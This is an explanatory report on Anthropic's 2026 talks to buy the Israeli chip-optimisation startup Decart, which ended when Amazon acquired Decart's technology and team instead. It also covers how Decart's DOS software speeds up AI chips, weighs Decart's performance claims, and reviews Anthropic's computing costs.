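# Anthropic's talks to buy the Israeli startup Decart, and how they ended (August to November 2026)

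## What happened, and who are the companies?

In August 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, negotiated to buy Decart for about $6 billion. Decart is an Israeli startup whose software gets more work out of AI chips. Anthropic withdrew in early September, and eleven weeks later Amazon agreed to buy the technology behind that software and hire Decart's founders and engineers. Amazon gave no price, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg it was about $7.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*.

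The main dates are these:

- 18 May 2026: Decart announced that it had raised $300 million, with the venture-capital firm Radical Ventures as lead investor.
- 10 August: Decart was in advanced talks to sell itself to a large technology company, according to Calcalist's *Israeli AI startup Decart nearing $6 billion sale, Musk’s SpaceX circling*, an exclusive from an Israeli business outlet.
- 12 August: Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was in talks to buy Decart for about $6 billion, in a story that Fortune reprinted the next day, by Doan, Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion*.
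- 7 September (already 8 September in Israel): Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had backed out, news that reached Israeli readers through Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026).
- 11–12 October: Press reports had Amazon seeking to buy Decart for about $7 billion, among them Berthiaume (2026), in *Amazon reportedly seeking $7B purchase of AI start-up Decart*.
- 23 November: Amazon announced its agreement with Decart in a statement on its website, subject to clearance by regulators.

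Decart published the first of these items and Amazon published the last. The information in between comes mostly from unnamed sources, and both Anthropic and Decart declined to comment when Bloomberg asked them in August. Some articles repeated other outlets' reporting, so the number of articles does not show how many sources there were. The Jerusalem Post in August and Globes in September repeated Bloomberg's news, while *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026) credited the same news to Reuters. Bloomberg and Calcalist are the outlets that most clearly had their own sources.

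Accounts differ on how far the talks had gone by mid-August. Calcalist reported advanced drafts and a possible signing within a week, while The Jerusalem Post reported that discussions were only in their early stages. Doan and colleagues said only that the parties had not finalised a deal. Later events fit Calcalist's account better. According to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026), Anthropic had "effectively completed" due diligence when it withdrew. Due diligence is a buyer's examination of a company's technology, contracts, finances and staff before signing. Bloomberg's two reports are only 26 days apart, and it is hard to fit such an examination into that time unless the talks were well under way when the public first heard of them.

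### Anthropic

Anthropic was founded by former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Calcalist, *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal*). In August 2026 Dina put Anthropic's valuation at around $965 billion. The company was then preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In early June it had confidentially filed its S-1, the document that registers an IPO with the US securities regulator. A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on the document before investors can read it. By September Globes expected the offering within weeks, at an estimated valuation of $2 trillion.

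Doan and colleagues wrote that Decart would have been Anthropic's largest known purchase. Dina counted at least four acquisitions by Anthropic earlier in 2026, all smaller.

### Decart's two lines of work

Three Israeli engineers founded Decart in 2023: Dean Leitersdorf, his brother Orian, and Moshe Shalev. Some accounts of the talks mention only Dean Leitersdorf, the chief executive, and Shalev. Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026) says the company is based in Tel Aviv, and i24NEWS reported that it had about 100 employees.

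What Decart sells depends on the difference between training and inference. Training produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests. A developer pays for training before a model has any users, and pays for inference with every request. Both usually run on AI accelerators, chips built or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Google has its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium, developed by its chip subsidiary Annapurna Labs.

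Decart's first line of work is software called the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), which makes training and inference faster and cheaper on these chips. Decart says that DOS runs on Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators, and that customers can add it to their existing infrastructure without replacing anything.

The other line consists of AI models that work with video in real time, which Decart calls world models. A world model generates or simulates an environment and updates it as a user or machine acts. One example is Oasis, which Decart first showed in October 2024 as an interactive virtual environment. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, the newest version, Oasis 3, generates data for training robots. The Jerusalem Post reports that it is also used to test self-driving systems.

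Lucy, the second model, fits the term "world model" more loosely. Decart describes it as a world model for "immersive experiences", but most people would call it a video editor that works instantly. It transforms live video as it comes in. In an example from Doan and colleagues, Lucy generates a video in which a shopper on camera appears to be trying on a dress or a bag. The fabric is rendered realistically, which online fashion retailers had long found difficult.

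Decart's two product lines are closely connected because live video leaves almost no time for computation. At the 100 frames per second that Decart gives as its top speed, the system must finish a new picture every ten milliseconds on average, and the company claims that Lucy responds to a user's input in under 30 milliseconds. A team must be very good at inference before it can sell such a product, and Decart runs both of its models on DOS. One source told Doan and colleagues that the live video showed how good Decart's infrastructure engineers were.

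In public, though, Decart had presented itself mostly through its video models. *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* (Garfinkle, 2025) introduced the company to Fortune's readers under a headline about its pursuit of "the future of real-time creative AI", and the interview with Dean Leitersdorf opened over a Sabrina Carpenter music video. In July 2026, a month before the sale talks became public, Leitersdorf described at a conference in Paris how Decart trains its AI on text and millions of hours of video so that it can simulate real-world physics. "I really can't imagine being in any other market," he told his Bloomberg interviewer. In the eventual sale, Amazon is taking DOS and the people but not the models.

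### Customers and revenue

Decart said in May that it was earning "significant revenue" by licensing DOS to cloud providers, AI labs and hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. It gave no figure. It named Amazon as a strategic customer but did not name the AI labs, so outsiders cannot tell how many paying customers DOS had or how much of the revenue came from Amazon.

More is known about who used the video models. eBay was an investor and a customer, according to Doan and colleagues. Leitersdorf said in Paris that advertising companies used the technology, as did influencers, such as CodeMiko, who stream on Twitch, TikTok and YouTube. Decart listed virtual try-on, advertising inside videos, social platforms and gaming among Lucy's live uses.

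金融界's *Anthropic 放弃 60 亿美元收购 Decart 交易* (2026), a finance portal's reprint of a TMTPost article, said that Decart's graphics and game models had no stable revenue yet and that Oasis was closer to a technical demonstration than a mature product. This judgement is second-hand and deserves limited weight, but it is consistent with Decart's own wording. The company reported significant revenue from DOS licences, whereas it said of Lucy that leading enterprises had deployed it, which could be true even if Lucy earned very little.

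Amazon was Decart's supplier, customer and sales partner well before it was a bidder. Amazon (2025) said in December 2025 that Decart was using its Trainium chips to generate real-time video four times faster than before and at half the cost of GPUs, and in the same passage named Anthropic as another Trainium customer. By May 2026 Decart also had a commercial agreement with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to jointly sell real-time world models to Amazon's cloud customers. Decart had redesigned its model's architecture to suit the Trainium chip, and its engineers worked directly with those at Annapurna Labs. On 10 August, two days before Anthropic's name came out, Calcalist listed Amazon among the companies believed to be interested in Decart.

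### Funding and valuation

Decart raised more than $450 million in four rounds over three years, according to ActuIA's *Why Nvidia is Betting on Decart*. The two latest rounds account for $400 million of this. The early backers included the venture-capital firms Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Zeev Ventures, and by August 2026 Sequoia was the largest investor, Calcalist reported.

In August 2025 Decart, then about two years old, raised $100 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. In May 2026 it raised another $300 million in a round led by Radical Ventures. The new investors were Nvidia, Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and the venture arms of Adobe, Toyota and eBay, and the three early firms took part again. ActuIA calls the 2025 round a "Series B", and InvestGame's *Decart Raises $300m Series B at ~$4B Valuation* (2026) gives the second the same label. The individual backers included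 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who, as InvestGame noted, had by then moved to Anthropic.

Two errors about the May round recur in the press, and both concern later bidders for Decart. Globes wrote that Nvidia led the round, but by Decart's own account Nvidia was one of several new participants. Israel National News' *Israeli startup Decart raises $300 million in funding round* described the round as "backed by NVIDIA and Amazon", which makes Amazon sound like a shareholder. Decart's announcement called Amazon a strategic customer at the centre of its partnerships and left it out of the list of investors. Calcalist's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* also said Amazon joined as a strategic customer. The confusion is understandable, since Decart put Amazon and the new investors in one paragraph under a headline about backers who were "both customers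 and investors". But nothing in Decart's account gives Amazon a stake, and of the two bidders, only Nvidia entered the sale talks as an existing shareholder.

The valuation in May is less certain than the sum raised, because Decart did not publish one. The Wall Street Journal reported a figure of almost $4 billion, which other outlets soon repeated, including SiliconANGLE in *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026), although ActuIA pointed out that the parties had not confirmed it. If the figure includes the new money, as such figures commonly do, investors valued the existing business at about $3.7 billion. That is roughly a fifth more than nine months earlier, a modest rise for an AI company in 2026. Less than three months later, the reported asking range was well above the May valuation. On 10 August, Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026)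 gave a sale price of $5 billion in its headline, and Calcalist reported $6 billion to $7 billion the same day.

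## How does Decart's software get more work out of a chip?

AI chips sit idle much of the time because they need data that hasn't arrived yet, and Decart built DOS to reduce that idle time. The potential gain from such software depends on how much idle time there was to begin with and how much of it other engineers have already eliminated.

### Why a fast chip sits idle

An accelerator does its arithmetic in units beside a small, very fast on-chip memory. A large model's parameters do not fit there, so they stay in a bigger memory next to the chip, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chip must fetch them before it can use them, and the fetching is the slow part. Amazon's Trainium3 can do 2.52 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, as Deutscher reports, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives its memory bandwidth as 4.9 terabytes (TB) a second. The chip could therefore do about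 500 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a program does fewer than that with each byte, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

The general rule is:

> running time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Engineers call a program compute-bound when the first term is larger and memory-bound when the second is. The dividing line depends on the chip, so the same program can be compute-bound on one chip and memory-bound on another. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the line at about 226 operations per byte for Trainium2 and between 300 and 560 for recent Nvidia and Google chips, counting operations on 16-bit numbers.

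Language models are usually memory-bound when they write, because they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the chip has to read the model's active parameters again for each one. *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, calculates the resulting speed limit for a coding model on an Nvidia H100. For each token, the chip reads 3.3 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 6.6 GB, plus about 0.5 GB of stored context. The H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, so a single user can get at most about 470 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Each parameter needs only about one multiplication and one addition, which is roughly one operation per byte read, and the chip could do around 300 per byte.

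A provider can improve this ratio by batching, which means serving many users at once so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. The chip then produces more tokens in total, but each user may wait longer for the next one. At AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2025, Joe Rowell of Poolside, a company that trains coding models, compared this to choosing between a truck and a sports car, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of the session posted by Kazuya.

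Real programs take longer than the formula's minimum. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, ran Cohere's model at 185 tokens a second, 39% of the limit. Much of the loss comes from the way the work is divided. A model normally runs as a long series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation across the chip's cores. A kernel cannot start until every core has finished the previous one. An H100 has 132 cores, so if a kernel consists of 200 equal pieces, the first 132 run together, and then the other 68 run while 64 cores sit idle. A model has dozens of kernels in every layer, so this idle time adds up.

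### What kernel fusion saves

Kernel fusion joins several kernels into one so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. Suppose a model scales every number in a 1 GB block of data, then adds a constant, then replaces any negative result with zero. Three separate kernels would each read 1 GB and write 1 GB, moving 6 GB in total. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations on the chip, and writes the result once, moving 2 GB. At 5 TB a second, roughly the speed of Trainium3's memory, moving the data takes 1.2 milliseconds with separate kernels and 0.4 milliseconds with the fused one.

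Memory access limits the speed of both versions, because the arithmetic takes so little time. If each number takes two bytes, there are 500 million numbers and 1.5 billion operations to do. Even a chip that did only ten trillion such operations a second would finish them in 0.15 milliseconds.

Fusion saves a much smaller share of the time on large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in a model. For two square matrices with 10,000 rows each, stored as one-byte numbers, reading both and writing the result moves 0.3 GB, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. Each of the 100 million results needs 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions. Those 2 trillion operations take 0.8 milliseconds at 2.5 quadrillion a second, and the chip can move nearly all of the data while it calculates. Fusing a simple follow-up step into this multiplication saves about 0.04 milliseconds,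 or 5% of the total, compared with two thirds in the first example. Cohere likewise says that separate kernels work well for training and for reading a user's prompt, because the multiplications there are large enough to keep every core busy.

Engineers can also fuse far more than three operations. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025) describes how a Stanford group put a whole run through a small language model, Llama 1B, into a single "megakernel". The group had to carry out dozens of different operations inside one program, stop them competing for the small on-chip memory, and replace the synchronisation that a GPU normally does automatically between kernels. *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at around 50% over the best existing serving software for a small model serving one user at a time. It treats large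 models and large batches as a separate problem.

Cohere's engineers later did the same for their larger model. Each core works through its own list of small tasks and starts each one as soon as its inputs are ready, without waiting for the other cores. It can begin loading parameters before the inputs arrive. This version reached 292 tokens a second, 62% of the memory limit and 1.58 times vLLM's speed. In a complete server, the end-to-end gain was 1.25 to 1.41 times. Cohere said the hard part was tracking when each task could start, since one miscount can freeze the whole program much later.

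Cohere published its code, so anyone can check these figures. They are a good yardstick for Decart's.

### What Decart has disclosed about DOS

Decart has described DOS mostly in outline. According to its product description, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, DOS sits between the model and the chip and adjusts the kernels, the compilers, and the runtime to the hardware. The runtime manages the work while the model runs. A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, and a good one also fuses some kernels. In its May announcement, Decart said that the compilers are its own and that DOS also covers tools for writing kernels and the design of models to suit the hardware.

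More detail comes from the company's posts about its video model Lucy. Decart's *Lucy 2.5*, published in July 2026, lists three improvements to the software beneath the model:

- **Smaller number formats.** Lucy runs partly on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which Decart says makes compute-bound operations up to four times faster. Smaller numbers also take up fewer bytes, and recent chips have circuits that process them at a higher rate.
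- **Sparse attention.** Attention is the step in which a model relates each part of its input to the others, and it takes up most of Lucy's computation. Decart's algorithm identifies redundant calculations as the model runs and skips them, with no loss of accuracy according to the company.
- **Deeper kernel fusion.** Larger fused kernels and megakernels cut the trips to HBM and the cost of starting each kernel.

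In the formula, small formats raise the peak arithmetic rate and reduce the bytes, and sparse attention reduces the operations. Fusion reduces the bytes and also the waiting, which the formula leaves out. Unlike fusion, which leaves the calculation essentially as it was, small formats and sparse attention change it, so someone has to check that the output is still good enough.

Decart went further with the previous version. *Introducing Lucy 2* describes how Decart's engineers ran small timing tests on the chip, built a cycle-by-cycle model of its behaviour, and then shaped the AI model's architecture to suit the chip. So Lucy is fast partly because Decart was free to redesign it. Customers who bring a finished model to DOS do not get that benefit, although Decart advertises that DOS makes "the same model" run faster.

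The most specific account concerns Amazon's Trainium chip. Decart had run everything on Nvidia GPUs until the summer of 2025, when an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference and Decart agreed to test Trainium, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*. At re:Invent that December, Orian Leitersdorf, Decart's chief scientist, explained why the chip suited live video. Trainium has a few large cores, each with a big on-chip memory, whereas a GPU has many small cores. Decart could therefore keep the model's intermediate results on the chip throughout instead of sending them to HBM. Sending them there had been one of Decart's biggest sources of delay. Trainium also has separate units for communication between chips, so it can transfer data while it computes. Decart's engineers programmed the chip in the Neuron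 Kernel Interface (NKI), Amazon's language for controlling it directly.

Deutscher could not establish whether Decart's compilers are meant to replace the ones chip makers supply or to add to them. Decart also has not explained how much of the tuning DOS does automatically and how much its engineers do by hand for each customer. That split affects what the software would be worth if the engineers left, because an automatic tool would keep working, but hand-tuned kernels would need new work for every new chip and model.

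### Why changing chips takes months

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework whose code does not depend on a particular chip. In principle a compiler can translate that code for any accelerator, but fast kernels depend closely on the chip's layout. A GPU kernel divides its work among more than a hundred similar cores. *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* describes a Trainium core as having separate engines for matrices, vectors and single numbers, with on-chip memories between them and main memory. Google's TPU has one dense matrix unit at its centre, along with a vector unit and special cores for looking up data. A division of work that suits one of these chips can leave much of another idle.

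No compiler handles all the differences between chips. According to the Berkeley research blog ADRS (2025), the main compilers each support only a few kinds of hardware, and new accelerators often need hand-written kernels for basic operations such as matrix multiplication. Compilers still provide a decent start. Google's already fuses operations, and Rowell described taking Trainium code that was perhaps 80% of the way there and improving it step by step in NKI. For each step, an engineer has to find what is stalling the chip, rewrite a kernel and measure again. According to SiliconANGLE, adapting a model to each new chip can take months, and Decart says DOS shortens this to a few weeks.

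Part of the job is becoming easier without Decart. In October 2026 Amazon released TorchNeuron, an open-source tool that lets developers run existing PyTorch code on Trainium after changing one setting, according to *亚马逊收购Decart DOS优化栈，自研芯片软件生态补位战提速* (陆, 2026), a report for a Chinese business daily. But that code may still run slowly. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) distinguishes compatibility, which lets familiar code run, from optimisation, which determines how it performs. Open-source projects are working on optimisation too, so DOS has more competition in this area than Decart's marketing suggests. PyTorch's *TokenSpeed-Kernel*, for example, describes a system that puts fast kernels for several makes of chip behind a common interface.

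### Live video as a training ground

A camera that films at 30 frames a second delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds. Software that edits the video live has to finish each frame in about that time or fall behind. For a recorded clip, a provider can process several frames at once and deliver a steady 30 a second, even if each frame takes a long time. GeekRadar points out that this does not help in a live conversation, where the viewer sees the delay whenever someone moves.

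Lucy is a diffusion model, so it starts each frame as pure noise and cleans it up in several passes through the whole network. It also uses the frames it has already generated to keep the video consistent, so it cannot work far ahead. Under these conditions, overheads that other developers ignore become serious. If each frame took four passes of 500 kernels, and the chip lost five microseconds between one kernel and the next, the gaps alone would take 10 milliseconds, nearly a third of the time available. In a job with large batches, each kernel would run for much longer, so the same gaps would hardly matter. Decart says it uses megakernels because chip makers designed accelerators mainly for throughput, and live video exposes overheads that go unnoticed in high-throughput jobs.

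Sending the video to the data centre and back adds to the delay from the chip, and Decart built its own streaming system to keep that added time short. The company gives Lucy's response time as under 30 milliseconds in its May announcement and under 40 in its description of DOS, and does not explain the difference. Neither figure measures the whole delay between a person's movement and its appearance on the viewer's screen.

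Lucy 2.5 edits full-HD video at 30 frames a second, but that is better evidence of the engineers' skill than of what DOS adds. A small model runs faster than a large one on any software, and outsiders do not know how large Lucy is or how fast it would run without DOS.

Oasis has a looser deadline and, by Decart's account, responds to a user's action in under 200 milliseconds. The first version generated each frame of a game resembling Minecraft from the player's keystrokes and mouse movements, without a game engine. Oasis 3, which appeared in June 2026, generates driving scenes seen from several cameras. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of startups, describes a test in which a New York street gradually turned into a generic Western city, the controls lagged and cars passed through objects. Most of these faults probably lie in the model, so faster kernels would not fix them.

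### Eight times faster on the same hardware

Decart claimed in its May announcement that its live AI ran eight times faster than any comparable system on equivalent hardware. The company did not name the system it used for comparison, the chip or the model.

The number eight appears in two other places. The same announcement gives DOS 2.0 a speed of more than 1,600 tokens a second for AI agents, roughly eight times the "industry average of around 200". The description of DOS lists eight times more tokens per second on Google's TPUs than an unexplained "baseline", and 30 times more video frames on Trainium, also against a baseline.

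An average of 200 tokens a second is easy to beat. Decart says that DOS reaches 1,500 on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that many companies serve. Baseten's *How we made the fastest GPT-OSS on NVIDIA GPUs 60% faster* reports more than 650 on the same model, a result that the independent tester Artificial Analysis verified in 2025. Cerebras (2025) advertised up to 3,000 on its own unusual chips. Decart's figure is 2.3 times Baseten's, but some of that difference could come from newer chips or from spreading the model over more of them. Decart makes a more modest claim in its description of DOS, which promises responses up to three times faster than "leading systems". That is probably the better guide to its advantage over good competitors.

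The speed of a single response also doesn't show how many users the chip can serve at that speed. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* shows how an outsider can test this fairly. It fixes the speed at 50 tokens a second per user and measures each chip's total output, which is 44,489 tokens a second for Nvidia's B200. Decart has published a similar curve for DOS on Nvidia hardware, but compares it with a "market average" without explaining what that average includes.

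Another way to test the claim is to look at model FLOPS utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a model uses. Amazon says that 40% to 50% counts as well optimised. Starting from 40%, software that does the same calculation in the same number format on the same chip can improve performance by a factor of at most 2.5, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. An eightfold gain would require a starting point of 12.5% or less. Some programs do run that badly, particularly where fast response matters more than volume. Otherwise, much of the gain has to come from smaller number formats, skipped calculations or a redesigned model.

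Nobody outside Decart appears to have tested the eightfold claim. ActuIA notes that the 1,600-token figure comes from Decart and that no third party has audited it. The speed comparison on the website of Cogito, Decart's service for running language models, is a simulation.

### A hundred times cheaper

Decart also claimed "more than a 100x improvement in cost efficiency" in May, again without naming a workload or a baseline. Deutscher took the claim to apply only to some neural networks. Other accounts suggest it refers to video. According to Contrary Research, Decart's engineers say they have cut the cost of generating video with diffusion models from hundreds or thousands of dollars an hour to well under $0.25.

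This is hard to reconcile with Decart's other figures. Its description of DOS puts the cost of real-time video at $0.01 a second, or $36 an hour, which is 144 times as much as $0.25 an hour. Contrary Research also mentions streamers who used the technology at a computing cost of a few dollars an hour. The figures may refer to different models, resolutions and dates, or one may be a price and another only the cost of computing. Decart has not published enough information to explain the difference.

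The baseline matters even more for the saving than it did for speed. Orian Leitersdorf told the re:Invent audience that an ordinary video model needs two to three minutes to make a ten-second clip, which is 12 to 18 times slower than real time. Such a model usually creates a scene from a written description, while Lucy changes existing video. If Decart compared the two, a large part of the saving came from the choice of model. A newer chip could account for another large part. In tests by SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB300 system performed up to 100 times better than a well-tuned H100 at some settings, with the GB300 using 4-bit numbers and the H100 using 8-bit.

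So a hundredfold saving is possible for a particular product compared with an older way of making video, but there is no good reason to expect it from installing DOS under an existing model. ActuIA includes the cost figure among those that no outsider has audited.

### Four times faster at half the cost on Trainium3

The third claim, which Amazon announced in December 2025, is better documented. In a statement published among AWS's customer stories, Dean Leitersdorf said that "early testing" on Trainium produced up to four times as many frames as "top GPUs", with twice the cost efficiency, and cut the delay from 40 milliseconds to 10. The workload was Decart's own live video. Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Decart had reached at most 26 frames a second on a GPU and was approaching 101 on Trainium.

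At 26 frames a second each frame takes 38 milliseconds, and at 101 it takes 10, so the frame rates and the delays seem to describe the same result. Orian Leitersdorf described the gain as two doublings in speed, from the best GPUs to Trainium2 and from Trainium2 to Trainium3. TechBriefly's *Decart partners with AWS to boost real-time video AI capabilities* (2025), published the week of the announcement, lists Lucy at up to 40 frames a second on Trainium2 and describes 100 on Trainium3 as a goal. So the fourfold gain was very new when Amazon advertised it, and perhaps not yet settled.

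Leitersdorf claimed that the Trainium system was twice as cost-efficient, which means each frame costs half as much. A reader of Amazon's press release could instead take "half the cost" to mean that the system costs half as much to run and is also four times faster, which would make each frame cost one-eighth as much. If the system produced four times as many frames at half the cost per frame, it must have cost about twice as much per hour as the GPUs in the comparison.

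Most importantly, the claim compares two kinds of chip, so it does not show how Trainium3 performs with and without DOS. Decart had adapted Lucy's architecture to Trainium but has not said whether it did the same for the GPU. According to GeekRadar, Decart also did not identify the GPU or give enough information about resolution, batching and picture quality for anyone to repeat the test.

Amazon did vouch for one related figure. In Decart's May announcement, Nafea Bshara, the head of Annapurna Labs, said that Lucy 2 used more than 80% of Trainium3's peak arithmetic. Bshara was in a good position to know, but he was not neutral, because Amazon sold the chip and was Decart's partner. The result is very good but not unique. Amazon reports that Odyssey, another startup that builds world models, also reached 80% on Trainium3 with only minimal help from Amazon. Odyssey did so in training, where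 large batches make high utilisation easier than in live video, so Decart's result was probably harder to achieve. Still, two small companies reached the same level on the same chip, which suggests that the chip itself is partly responsible.

### Would the gains carry over to a language model?

Decart says it did not build its technology for language models first. On its Cogito website, it describes the service as the result of applying its video software to open language models, and claims the service is about five times as fast as a typical provider. The baseline is 200 tokens a second, as in the other claims.

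The two kinds of model put different loads on a chip. A video model processes a whole frame at once, so each parameter the chip fetches is used in many calculations. With good software, the arithmetic units can stay busy, which is how Lucy can reach 80%. A language model writing for one user does only about one operation per byte fetched, so no kernel can bring its arithmetic near 80%. Better kernels can at most use all of the memory bandwidth. In Cohere's example, vLLM already used 39% of that bandwidth, so perfect kernels would have made the model 2.6 times faster. A very good megakernel made it 1.58 times faster.

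Other methods can go past that limit. Baseten went from about 400 tokens a second to 650 with speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. One reading of the parameters can then yield more than one token. Smaller number formats reduce the number of bytes to be read. These techniques are widely known, and the free software uses many of them. vLLM's *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes kernel fusion and work to reduce communication delays on the same open model that Decart uses for its figure. A company that serves a large language model to millions of people will have done much of this already, with engineers who know the model better than any supplier could.

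If a developer already uses 40% to 50% of its chips' arithmetic capacity in training, reaching Lucy's 80% would make training only 1.6 to 2 times faster. Most of the work in training is large matrix multiplications, where fusion helps least, and a big training run also loses time to communication among thousands of chips. Decart has published no result for a training run of that size.

Decart's experience in finding out why a chip is waiting should carry over best, especially on Trainium and TPUs, where outside engineers have had less time to look for improvements than on Nvidia's GPUs. Decart's own multiples are consistent with this, at 30 on Trainium, eight on TPUs, and at most three over leading systems in its comparison on Nvidia hardware, although they mix video with text and mostly lack a stated baseline. For a language model that its owner has already tuned well on Nvidia chips, the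 25% to 41% that Cohere gained in a working server is a more realistic expectation than any of the numbers Decart advertises. The gain could be larger on Trainium and TPUs. Even much smaller gains are useful to a company that does a great deal of inference. Rowell, for example, said that Poolside would take a "dirty hack" that saved 1%.

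## Why would Anthropic want it?

The reported reasons for Anthropic's interest come from the unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. One told Doan and colleagues that Decart's chip software could help Anthropic's existing infrastructure handle more demand. One person, possibly the same one, said that Decart's team would join Anthropic's inference and performance organisation, presumably to make Claude faster and cheaper to run. Neither statement included a figure for how much extra demand the software could handle.

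Both statements suggest that Anthropic wanted DOS and its engineers more than the video models, though some retellings lost this distinction. 许, in *IPO前大动作！Anthropic拟60亿美元收购芯片优化公司Decart AI*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, credited both the world models and the chip software with helping Anthropic expand its capacity cheaply. Bloomberg's source had said this only of the software. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes $6 Billion Decart Acquisition to Boost AI Efficiency*, thought it unclear whether the software or the video models interested Anthropic more, since the video models could have widened its range of products. That may have been part of the appeal, but if Anthropic had mainly wanted Lucy and Oasis, it would more likely have put their makers in a group that develops models.

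Anthropic must have had a strong reason to want Decart, which would have cost 15 times as much as Anthropic's largest disclosed acquisition until then. According to Curry, that was Coefficient Bio, for $400 million.

### What computing cost Anthropic

Anthropic's finances became public only after the talks had ended. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October with results to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, the same three months in which Anthropic examined Decart and withdrew. Revenue in that quarter was $16,956 million, about twelve times the $1,382 million of a year earlier, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported. Computing costs grew even faster than sales between the second quarter and the third, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*,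 a newsletter that analysed the filing:

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic attributed the loss "primarily" to $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss by itself is weak evidence of trouble with computing costs. The adjusted operating margin is a better measure because it excludes those charges and stock-based pay. It fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third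 quarter*, and Anthropic attributed most of the fall to the short-term contracts.

Those contracts accounted for just over half of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic said that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year agreements. That premium is only part of the $5.0 billion, which is the full price of the capacity.

Much of the money may have gone to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out data centres. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5,028 million in the same quarter, and that Bloomberg had identified this customer as Anthropic. The two sums nearly match, although neither company's filing connects them. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that SpaceX's capacity runs on Nvidia GPUs. Other engineers have already done the most tuning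 on these chips, and Decart claims its smallest advantage on them.

Software that gets more work out of the chips would have been most valuable if it let Anthropic serve more users with the Trainium and TPU chips it has under long-term contracts, and so rent less of the expensive extra capacity at short notice. The saving would not have come quickly, though. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the two main SpaceX agreements, either side can end them on 90 days' notice, but can give that notice only from January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other.

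Computing cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving Claude's customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest paid for research and development. An efficiency gain limited to serving customers would therefore have affected less than $3 billion of costs in those six months. The gain would probably have applied more widely, because developers also run models heavily during research, for instance to generate the attempts from which a new model learns. Decart says that DOS speeds up training too.

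### What outsiders could see in August

Anthropic looked more financially comfortable when Bloomberg reported the talks than it did in November. Anthropic (2026) gave no financial results when it announced its confidential S-1, so the public had only press reports and the company's occasional statements. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a research page that the software vendor AllMind wrote before the S-1 became public, cites a revenue run-rate (current sales projected over a full year) of $47 billion that Anthropic gave in May. Curry wrote in August that Anthropic had reportedly just had its first profitable quarter, and the S-1 later confirmed an operating profit for April to June.

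The amendment's biggest change was to the known size of Anthropic's commitments, which the amended filing lists at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. AllMind, counting only what Anthropic had announced, put them at more than $180 billion. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion comes from the October version, in which Anthropic had left the overall total blank. Some of the difference comes from contracts signed after 30 September, which the $895.4 billion includes. About $213.8 billion of that total may never fall due, because one side can still terminate the arrangement or because the arrangement depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money.

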